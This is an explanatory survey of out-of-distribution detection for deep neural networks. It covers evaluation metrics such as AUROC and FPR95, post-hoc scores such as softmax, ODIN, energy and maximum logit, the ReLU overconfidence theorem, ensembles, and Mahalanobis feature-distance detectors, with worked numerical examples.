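# Out-of-distribution detection in deep neural networks and its theoretical limits

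## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs to a machine learning model that come from a different distribution than its training data. A distribution here is the set of probabilities with which inputs and their correct labels occur, so chest X-rays from one hospital follow a different distribution from holiday photographs. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). An OOD detector flags the others so that software can withhold the model's answer or pass the case to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver when the scene is unlike anything in its training data. Most of the research concerns deep neural networks, which compute their output through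 many successive layers of simple numerical units, and in particular image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

A classifier must choose a label from a fixed list, even when none of them fits the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs, which still outputs "cat" or "dog" when shown a photograph of a horse. The probability that accompanies the label is not a reliable warning of such errors. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It mislabelled only 1.69% of the test digits, but when given random noise, it assigned its top-ranked digit an average probability of 91%.

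High test accuracy cannot reveal this failure because developers usually test on a held-out part of the data they collected, where every picture belongs to a known class. Accuracy is an average over the test distribution, so inputs with zero probability under that distribution do not affect it. Two cat-and-dog networks that agree on every test picture have the same accuracy, even if they differ completely on horses. A model can therefore pass its tests and then fail "undetected" in service, as Diers and Pigorsch put it. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the possible OOD examples are endless, so retraining a network on them with an added class for "everything else" would take a lot of computation and eventually become intractable.

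### Score, threshold and abstention

Detectors differ a great deal in their inner workings but share a common form. Engineers train a model on ID data and choose a function that turns any input $x$ into a single number, the score $s(x)$, which should be higher for inputs more like the training data. They also fix a threshold $\tau$. If $f(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives, the complete system behaves as follows:

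$$
\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } s(x) < \tau \end{cases}
$$

The threshold $\tau$ is commonly set so that 95% of ID inputs not used in training pass. This requires no OOD examples, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what the OOD inputs will be. An ID input that falls below the threshold is a false alarm, and an OOD input that passes is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Some papers, including *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), reverse the sign and flag high scores instead, which makes no substantive difference.

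*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to place the detector: a separate filter that examines the input before the classifier runs, a rejector that uses what the classifier computes, and a single model with rejection built in as an extra output. A separate filter works with any classifier, but it cannot use signs of difficulty in the classifier's output. Many detectors for neural networks therefore use numbers that the network already produces.

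To see what those numbers are, it helps to follow one picture through the network. Each layer turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. Near the end stands a vector of activations, often several hundred numbers long, called the features; pictures that the network treats alike tend to have features that lie close together. The last layer combines the features into one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

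$$
p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}
$$

The softmax converts logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and logits of 4 and 0 into 0.98 and 0.02. Its exponential turns modest differences between logits into near-certainty, and Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute many overconfident predictions to this. Because the probabilities of the known classes must sum to one, the softmax cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

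Another kind of score comes from a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs rather than sorting them into classes. It assigns each input a likelihood, which is a probability or, for continuous data, a probability density. Intuitively, an image of a horse should have a low likelihood under a model of cats and dogs.

### What counts as a shift

Researchers distinguish two ways a distribution $P(X,Y)$ can change, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ its correct label. In a semantic shift, inputs come from classes that were absent from training, like the horse. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same. For example, a pencil sketch of a cat is still labeled "cat", even if all the training pictures were photographs.

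Most work on OOD detection aims to detect only semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, gives the usual reason, which is that a classifier should be able to label the sketched cat, so the sketch counts as ID. But this is a choice, and Yang and colleagues note that in high-risk work such as medical image classification, one may want a model to reject any input that departs from its training distribution. For graphs (networks of nodes and links, such as molecules), Cai and colleagues show that a graph of a known class from a new domain is ID if the target is new classes, but can be OOD if the target is new sources. Flagging that graph could therefore be correct or a false alarm, and a reported performance figure means little unless one knows which target was used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) disputes that the common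 detectors address whether an input comes from the training distribution at all.

Shifts also differ in size. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs are plainly different. For the cat-and-dog network, a photograph of a fox is near-OOD because the fur, the four legs and the grass in the background all occur in the training pictures. A close-up of a house number is far-OOD. One standard far-OOD benchmark uses CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) as the ID data and SVHN (digits cropped from street scenes) as the OOD data. There is no agreed measure of distance for separating near from far. *COOkeD* defines near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift and far-OOD data as having a strong covariate shift as well, while others go by general similarity.

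Several neighbouring tasks use much the same tools. Anomaly detection separates normal from abnormal inputs without having to sort the normal ones into classes. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label known classes correctly and reject unknown ones. Yang and colleagues regard it as the same problem as out-of-distribution detection, but with a different benchmark tradition. Researchers split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown instead of bringing in a second dataset. Misclassification detection aims to flag wrong answers whatever the input's origin, including a blurred image of a cat labelled "dog", even though the image is in-distribution.

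### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 99 inputs in 100 are ID, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore report two other numbers.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted, as the threshold slides from high to low. The area beneath it has a simpler meaning. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half:

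$$
\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{ID}} > s_{\text{OOD}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{ID}} = s_{\text{OOD}})
$$

A detector that scores inputs at random gets an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Suppose four ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs score 0.6 and 0.3. They form eight pairs of one ID and one OOD input, and a pair is in the right order if the ID input scores higher. The three highest ID scores are above both OOD scores, which gives six pairs in the right order. The ID score of 0.4 is above 0.3 but below 0.6, which gives one more. The AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875.

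FPR95 (false positive rate, with ID as the positive class) is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and lower is better. In the example, accepting three of the four ID inputs would reach only 75%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.4 to accept the fourth. The OOD input at 0.6 then passes and the one at 0.3 does not, so FPR95 is 0.5, even though the detector scores fairly well on AUROC. A single low-scoring ID input causes this result. FPR95 typically depends heavily on the lowest-scoring few per cent of ID data.

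FPR95 has a different meaning in some papers because they treat OOD as the positive class. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, and in *What Information Matters?* (2026), on graphs, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the six scores above, the detector needs a threshold just over 0.6 to catch both OOD inputs, and that threshold also flags the ID input at 0.4. One of the four ID inputs is flagged, so FPR95 is 0.25 instead of 0.5 for the same detector on the same data. Hendrycks and Gimpel observe that AUROC does not have this ambiguity, because it stays the same when the two classes are swapped and the sign of the scores is reversed.

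In an early experiment, they trained a network to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text and used its largest softmax probability as the score. The AUROC was 0.80 for detecting Twitter posts but only 0.61, not far above chance, for detecting weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every ID input scored 0.51 and every OOD input 0.50, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a slight drift in the scores after deployment could make any threshold between them useless. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise the field for giving the threshold too little thought and propose an alternative measure that penalises poor separation between the two groups. The criticism is fair, since a working system has to use a single threshold.

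### Frequency and cost

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD inputs are. AUROC compares one input of each kind, whatever their proportions in practice, and FPR95 is a share of the OOD inputs alone. Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported a measure that does depend on the proportion, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. A random detector has an AUPR about equal to the proportion of OOD inputs in the test. Two of their experiments had an AUROC of 0.95 but different AUPRs for finding OOD inputs. The AUPR was 0.97 in a test on photographs, where 67% of inputs were OOD, and 0.60 in a test on news stories, where only 7.2% were. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the mix of inputs strongly affects precision, and where OOD inputs are rare, as in many clinical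 services, most alarms may be false.

The AUROC also doesn't account for how harmful each kind of mistake is. For the six scores above, it is 0.875 regardless of those harms or the share of OOD inputs, although both affect which threshold is better. A threshold of 0.4 gives no false alarms but misses half of the OOD inputs, while one just above 0.6 misses none but gives false alarms on a quarter of ID inputs. If OOD inputs are a third of the traffic, as in the sample, the two thresholds have equal expected harm when a miss is exactly as harmful as a false alarm. If they are 1% of the traffic, a miss has to be about fifty times as harmful as a false alarm before the higher threshold is better.

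### From rejection rules to deep networks

Statisticians worked out how to weigh errors against rejections long before deep learning. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the option of declining to answer to C. K. Chow in 1957, and Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived the general relation between how often an optimal system errs and how often it rejects. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a rejection a loss of $c$ and a right answer no loss. If the most probable class has probability $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the system should reject whenever $p < 1-c$. With $c = 0.2$, it should reject whenever $p$ is below 0.8. However, Chow assumed that the classes and their probabilities are known, which fails when a cat-and-dog classifier is given a horse. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore distinguish ambiguity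 rejection, for inputs on which the model cannot reliably tell the known classes apart, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data.

Novelty detection became a research topic for neural networks in the 1990s. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) argued that novel inputs are an important source of error once a network is in routine use. He proposed estimating the density of the training inputs and treating inputs in low-density regions as novel, and he tested this on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) fitted a mixture of Gaussians to "normal" states of a system, set a threshold on novelty, and used the method to detect epileptic seizures in medical recordings. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017, when Hendrycks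 and Gimpel presented their baseline for deep networks at a machine learning conference. The baseline scores each input by its largest softmax probability. The paper also provided test tasks in vision, language and speech, with AUROC as the common metric.

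## Scores computed from a classifier's outputs

The simplest detectors compute a score from the outputs of an already trained classifier. Researchers call them post-hoc methods because they don't change the network's weights. Most require very little computation beyond running the classifier.

### The maximum softmax probability

The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel uses the largest softmax probability as the score:

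$$
s(x) = \max_k p_k
$$

The baseline can work even when the probabilities are far too high, because only the order of the scores matters. The digit classifier that was confident about random noise still separated it from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits scored even higher. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached 0.95 against photographs of scenes. Results were weaker when the OOD inputs resembled the training data more. The digit classifier reached 0.85 against letters in printed typefaces, and a text classifier trained on 15 of 20 newsgroup subjects reached 0.75 against posts on the other five.

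*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published in 2021, still called this baseline "nontrivial to surpass". But it can miss many OOD inputs. For *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant tested the baseline on a CIFAR-10 network against crops from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. It had an AUROC of 0.953 but an FPR95 of 34.7%.

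### ODIN: temperature and a small push

The same paper introduced ODIN, which makes two changes to the baseline. The first divides every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. With $f_k(x)$ for the logit of class $k$, the probabilities become:

$$
p_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}
$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, whose top probability depends mostly on the gap between the largest logit and the next largest ones. A very large $T$ makes all the probabilities nearly equal, but the small differences that remain depend on the average gap between the largest logit and all the others. This helps because a network often gives a familiar image one or two logits close to the largest and several far below it. A photograph of a dog might get logits of 10 for "dog", 8 for "cat" and 0 for both "car" and "truck", while a foreign image gets 10, 6, 6 and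 6. The ordinary softmax gives the dog 0.88 and the foreign image 0.95, so the foreign image wrongly scores higher. At $T = 1000$ the dog scores higher, with 0.2514 against 0.2508.

ODIN's second change alters the image itself. The detector computes how the top probability would respond to a change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

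$$
\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x;T)\big)
$$

The network then processes the altered image, and its top probability is the score. For small $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the score rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of its absolute sensitivities to the pixels. Liang and colleagues found that these sensitivities tend to be larger for ID images, so the alteration raises ID scores more and widens the gap between ID and OOD scores.

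With both changes, the FPR95 on the TinyImageNet crops fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. In a harder test, the researchers trained the same kind of network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, and used the other 20 as OOD data. There, the two changes lowered the FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

The way they chose the settings also favoured the method. For each OOD dataset, they picked $T$ and $\varepsilon$ to minimise the FPR95 on 1,000 images from that same dataset. A user who does not know which OOD inputs to expect could not do this. They reported that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) nevertheless changed the search for $\varepsilon$ so that it needs no OOD data.

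### Maximum logit and energy

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, at any temperature. Suppose a three-class network gives one input the logits (10, 2, 1) and another (5, −3, −4), which is the first set with 5 subtracted from every entry. The top class has a probability of 0.9995 in both cases, so the baseline gives both inputs the same score, although the first produced much higher logits.

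The simplest way to keep this information is to use the largest logit as the score, which is 10 for the first input and 5 for the second. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed this score for classifiers with hundreds of classes, where the softmax has another weakness. Many classes look alike, so the softmax may spread the probability for a clear photograph of a familiar dog over several breeds. If three breeds each have a logit of 12, each gets a probability of one third. An unfamiliar object with logits of 4, 0 and 0 gets 0.96 for its top class, so the softmax baseline would flag the dog before the object, while the maximum logit would correctly flag the object first.

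On a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, using the maximum logit instead of the maximum softmax probability raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. More than half of that gain came from a single set of computer-generated blobs, on which the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On photographs of other kinds of scene, the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. The two scores performed nearly equally on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct. The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can assign several labels to one picture, for which a softmax makes little sense because the labels are not mutually exclusive.

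Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits. They borrowed a quantity from statistical physics, the free energy:

$$
E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}
$$

Inputs like the training data should have low energy, so the score is $-E(x)$. At $T = 1$, the two inputs above have energies of about −10 and −5, so the score separates them, as the maximum logit does. The two scores are similar because, with $K$ classes, $-E(x)$ exceeds the largest logit by at most $\log K$ (2.3 for ten classes), and by almost nothing when one logit is much larger than the rest.

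The connection with the softmax baseline takes one line. With $f_{\max}$ for the largest logit and $T = 1$:

$$
\log \max_k p_k = \log \frac{e^{f_{\max}(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}} = f_{\max}(x) - \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)} = f_{\max}(x) + E(x)
$$

For ID inputs, the largest logit tends to be high and the energy tends to be low. The baseline adds the two, so they largely cancel, and the score reflects how far the top logit exceeds the others but not the overall level of the logits. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gives an ID image a top probability of 1.00 and an out-of-distribution image of a house number 0.99, while their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

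In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the energy score cut the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%, compared with 35.7% for ODIN. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on texture images it fell from 0.885 to 0.852 even though the FPR95 improved. On CIFAR-100, the energy score's average FPR95 was still 73.6%. Raising the temperature made the score worse, so they recommend $T = 1$, which leaves no parameter to tune.

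Liu and colleagues also claim that the energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, but their argument for this is weaker. Setting $p(x)$ proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$ turns any energy into a density, but training a classifier does not fit that density to the data, because the standard loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit of an input, for example, lowers its energy by 5 and leaves the loss unchanged. They show that training pushes up the logit of the correct class, which tends to lower the energy of training inputs. That is a reason to expect the score to work, but it doesn't make the energy a measure of how common an input is.

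Later detectors build on these scores. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) combine the maximum logit with some of the next largest ones, choosing how many for each network. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they report an FPR95 6.73% lower than with the maximum logit alone.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the curvature of the energy instead of its value. The total curvature with respect to the logits is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. Their detector, FOLD, propagates this curvature back through the last layer to the partly normalised features. They report an average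 gain of 1.63% in AUROC over earlier methods.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of classifier becomes more certain as inputs move away from everything it was trained on. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. When the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ and vector $a$ are fixed. These patterns divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

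The proof follows an input $x$ as a factor $\alpha$ scales it up, so that it travels outwards along a ray:

1. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a region therefore cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
2. Inside this last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. One class has the steepest slope $v_k \cdot x$, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
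3. The top softmax probability is $1/(1 + \sum e^{-\text{lead}})$, summed over the other classes. As the leads grow without limit, it approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, because two classes with identical rows would never separate. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Two classes still tie for the steepest slope in some directions, but a direction picked at random has zero probability of being one of them.

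Suppose there are two classes and the larger logit's lead over the other grows by 0.2 per unit of distance. At a distance of 10 the lead is 2, and the top probability is 0.88. At a distance of 100 the lead is 20, and the top probability differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. Raising the temperature does not prevent this, because if the logits are divided by 1,000, the same confidence is still reached at 1,000 times the distance.

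The maximum logit and the energy score do not reliably fix this problem either. Both become nearly linear far along the ray, so if the logit of any class keeps rising, the input appears more and more like the training data by either score. The scores would eventually flag the input only if all the logits fall.

The theorem does not directly apply to real images, because their pixel values have a fixed range and cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident about it. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor required was 8.1. When they then brought the pixels back into the valid range, 99.9% of these images still received a confidence above 95%, so the failure also occurs for images with valid pixel values.

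The researchers also trained networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise images and all inputs close to them. In the same test, this reduced the share of overconfident predictions from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but the share was still 50.2% for a network trained on house numbers. Without the limit on pixel values, scaling an input far enough always produced high confidence. By contrast, they proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular training points, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

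### Ensembles and disagreement

A single network gives no sign of how much its answer depends on accidents of training. An ensemble addresses this by training several networks on the same data from different random starting points and comparing their answers. A cheaper variant, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times and switches off a random selection of its units each time. Both approximate Bayesian averaging, in which every possible setting $\theta$ of the weights contributes to the prediction according to how probable it is given the training data $D$:

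$$
p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta
$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a deep network, so in practice the average over a few members stands in for it. One can then use the entropy $H$ of the averaged probabilities as a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equal. But it does not distinguish members that are all unsure from members that contradict each other. The mutual information does, by subtracting the average entropy of the members:

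$$
I = H(\text{average of the members' probabilities}) - \text{average of the members' } H
$$

Take an ensemble of two cat-and-dog networks, with entropy in natural units:

| Probability of "cat" from each network | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 |

The first row could be a blurred photograph, on which both networks are rightly uncertain. In the second row the networks disagree, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The third row could be an easy picture of a cat, but it could equally be a fox that both networks classify as a cat with high confidence. The members were trained on the same pictures and labels, so they may well have learned the same shortcuts, such as treating pointed ears as proof of a cat, and disagreement cannot reveal errors that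 all the members share.

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extend the analysis of ReLU networks to ensembles and dropout. They increase one input feature without limit and hold the rest fixed, as when a single laboratory value in a patient's record becomes extreme. If every member's matrix $V$ has no zero entries in the region where the input ends up, each member's probabilities approach fixed values. Any measure of uncertainty computed from those probabilities then also approaches a fixed value, so it effectively stops rising beyond some distance. Ulmer and Cinà prove this convergence for the top probability, the variance between members, the entropy and the mutual information.

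They conclude that such methods cannot reliably identify OOD inputs, which goes somewhat further than the theorem, because a fixed level of uncertainty can still be high. If the members settle on different classes, their disagreement stays high and a threshold can detect it. Ulmer and Cinà's own experiment, on artificial data with two features, is consistent with this. Ordinary ensembles and dropout had large areas of constant uncertainty, but these were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ. Ulmer and Cinà accept that diverse members could succeed in theory, but cite several studies in which such methods often failed in practice.

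### Changing the activations before scoring

Another group of post-hoc methods alters the features just before the last layer turns them into logits, then applies one of the scores above. ReAct caps unusually large activations, ASH removes small ones, and SCALE multiplies the features by a factor that depends on their distribution. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) intervenes one step earlier in the network.

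In many image networks, the last stage before the features is a stack of activation maps, each a grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the picture. The network averages each map into a single number, and these averages are the features. Averaging loses information, since a two-by-two map with values 4, 0, 0, 0 and one with 1, 1, 1, 1 both have a mean of 1. On a CIFAR-10 network, Hassan and colleagues found that familiar pictures differed from textures more in the peaks of their maps than in the means.

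DAVIS therefore replaces each mean $\mu$ with $\mu + \gamma\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within the map and $\gamma$ is a constant chosen in advance. With $\gamma = 1$, the values for the two maps above become 2.73 and 1. A second version uses the largest value in each map instead, here 4 and 1. Neither version requires retraining. The network's original last layer computes new logits from the altered features, and the detector computes the energy or another score from those logits.

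Hassan and colleagues also re-ran many of the older detectors, including on networks that were not in the original papers. The table gives some of their results for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and Swin-B, a transformer, both trained on ImageNet-1K. Each figure is an average over five far-OOD datasets. The maximum-logit figures come from an earlier paper, so that row is less comparable with the rest.

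| Score | ConvNeXt-B: FPR95 | ConvNeXt-B: AUROC | Swin-B: FPR95 | Swin-B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 78.1% | 0.74 | 61.3% | 0.82 |
| ODIN | 77.6% | 0.59 | 85.6% | 0.46 |
| Maximum logit | 68.8% | 0.72 | 64.1% | 0.74 |
| Energy | 50.3% | 0.87 | 78.5% | 0.62 |
| ReAct | 51.6% | 0.88 | 59.4% | 0.85 |
| ASH (variant S) | 54.5% | 0.86 | 99.5% | 0.17 |
| SCALE | 49.0% | 0.88 | 97.6% | 0.29 |

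The ranking from the earlier papers does not hold on ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. The energy score and the methods that alter activations do much better than the softmax baseline on ConvNeXt-B, but on Swin-B the baseline beats all of them except ReAct. Despite its strong early results, ODIN is close to chance on both networks.

DAVIS does better on Swin-B, with an FPR95 of 37.2% against 49.6% for the best earlier method. The paper's headline reduction of 25.09% is relative to that earlier figure. This result combines DAVIS with a score based on distances between features, which had an FPR95 of 69.1% on its own, so the altered features clearly contributed a good deal. However, the published comparison shows the best combination for each network, and on the older ResNet-50 that was DAVIS with SCALE. A user without OOD examples would not know which combination to pick.

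On Swin-B, ASH's AUROC of 0.17 is far below chance, which means that it usually scored OOD images higher than ID images. Reversing the sign of its scores would give an AUROC of about 0.83, slightly better than the softmax baseline. But no one could tell from ID data alone that the sign needed reversing, and a threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs would have let through almost every OOD image.

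## Distances between internal features

A classifier's last layer discards most of what the features contain. If it turns 512 features into ten logits, at least 502 independent directions of change in the features leave every logit unchanged. An unfamiliar image can therefore differ from the training data in many ways that no score based on the logits can detect. Feature-based detectors avoid this loss by measuring how far an input's features lie from those of the training images.

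### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that later work still uses as a standard. It needs a trained classifier and its training images, and works in four steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its features $h(x)$.
2. Average the features within each class $c$ to obtain the class mean $\mu_c$.
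3. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its class, and compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all the differences. The matrix describes how widely features scatter around their class means in each direction.
4. For a new input, measure the distance to every class mean relative to that scatter, and keep the smallest.

The score is the negative of the smallest squared distance:

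$$
s(x) = -\min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)
$$

Suppose a class has two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, and its mean is at (0, 0). The point (4, 0) is two standard deviations from the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 2. The point (0, 0.5) has a Mahalanobis distance of 5, although it is only one-eighth as far from the mean in Euclidean distance. If the features are Gaussian, 95% of the class lies within a Mahalanobis distance of 2.45, so a detector with that threshold accepts (4, 0) and flags (0, 0.5).

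This weighting misses outliers that differ from the training data in a direction where the training data already vary widely. If the first feature measured how red an animal's fur is, and the cats and dogs in training varied widely in redness, a fox could be redder than nearly all of them and still pass as in-distribution.

Lee and colleagues based the Gaussian assumption on a link with the softmax. If the features of every class are Gaussian with the same $\Sigma$, and class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the data, Bayes' rule gives the class probabilities as the softmax of

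$$
-\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c
$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms are linear in the features, like the last layer of an ordinary classifier. Gaussian features are therefore consistent with a softmax classifier, but other distributions lead to the same formula, so a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features. Still, Lee and colleagues found that choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax. The cancelled term reflects how extreme the features are overall, which the softmax ignores and the Mahalanobis score includes.

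*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that all classes share one covariance matrix because there are too few examples per class. CIFAR-100, for instance, has 500 training images per class, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for 512 features. Pooling the classes helps, but *Igeood* (2022) notes that even the pooled matrix often has no inverse, so a pseudo-inverse replaces it. The pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to any direction in which the training features do not vary, so a deviation in that direction adds nothing to the distance, even though it should be a clear sign of an out-of-distribution input.

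On a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as OOD data, the basic detector had an FPR95 of 45.5%, better than the softmax baseline's 67.5% but much worse than ODIN's 13.5%. Lee and colleagues then added a small change to the pixels, as in ODIN, and combined scores from several layers of the network using learned weights. Together, these additions lowered the FPR95 to 3.6%.

They tuned these additions on images from the same OOD dataset they tested on. They also tried tuning on adversarial images, which are ID images altered to fool the classifier, and concluded that the method kept its performance. That is true for some dataset pairs, but in the house-number test the FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 24.2%, and for a CIFAR-100 network of the same type it rose from 8.1% to 58.1%.

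The layer weights are probably a weak point. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, fitted such weights on one OOD dataset at a time and found that the most heavily weighted layers changed with the dataset. They were early layers for some medical shifts and late layers for ImageNet. Even two near-OOD datasets for the same ImageNet classifier produced different weights.

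### Variants and the faults they repair

Most later versions use only the features just before the logits. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) credits Ren and colleagues with the relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant for near-OOD inputs. This method fits one additional Gaussian to all the training features, regardless of class, and subtracts the distance under this global Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class. The subtraction largely cancels deviations in directions unrelated to the classes.

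For example, suppose two equally common classes have means at (−10, 0) and (10, 0) and the same variances as before, 4 and 0.01. The input (0, 0), halfway between the classes, and the input (10, 0.5), slightly above one class mean, both have a squared distance of 25 to the nearest class, so the original detector gives them the same score. The global Gaussian has a variance of 104 horizontally and 0.01 vertically, so the squared distances to it are 0 and about 26. Subtracting these from 25 leaves 25 for (0, 0) and about −1 for (10, 0.5), which is the same as for the class mean itself. The relative distance can therefore miss a foreign input that differs from the training data only in directions that don't separate the classes.

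Müller and Hein addressed a different fault. The detector works well on some ImageNet classifiers and badly on others. They tested it on NINCO, a hand-checked set of photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. A SwinV2 network with 87.1% classification accuracy had an FPR95 of 58.2%, while a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%.

They traced much of the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features of a class followed a high-dimensional Gaussian, their lengths would all be close to one value. In the SwinV2 network, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. The detector tended to treat inputs with long feature vectors as OOD and those with short ones as ID, whether or not they were. This also explains why the detector often accepts plain black images, which produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors.

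Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distances, so (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). With this change, a measure of how far the scatter of individual classes departs from the shared matrix fell from 0.26 to 0.12 in the SwinV2 network and stayed at 0.05 in the vision transformer. Müller and Hein report consistent improvements across 44 ImageNet models. Normalisation discards any useful signal in the length itself, and they cite earlier work in which OOD inputs had shorter feature vectors, mostly in simple networks with very long training.

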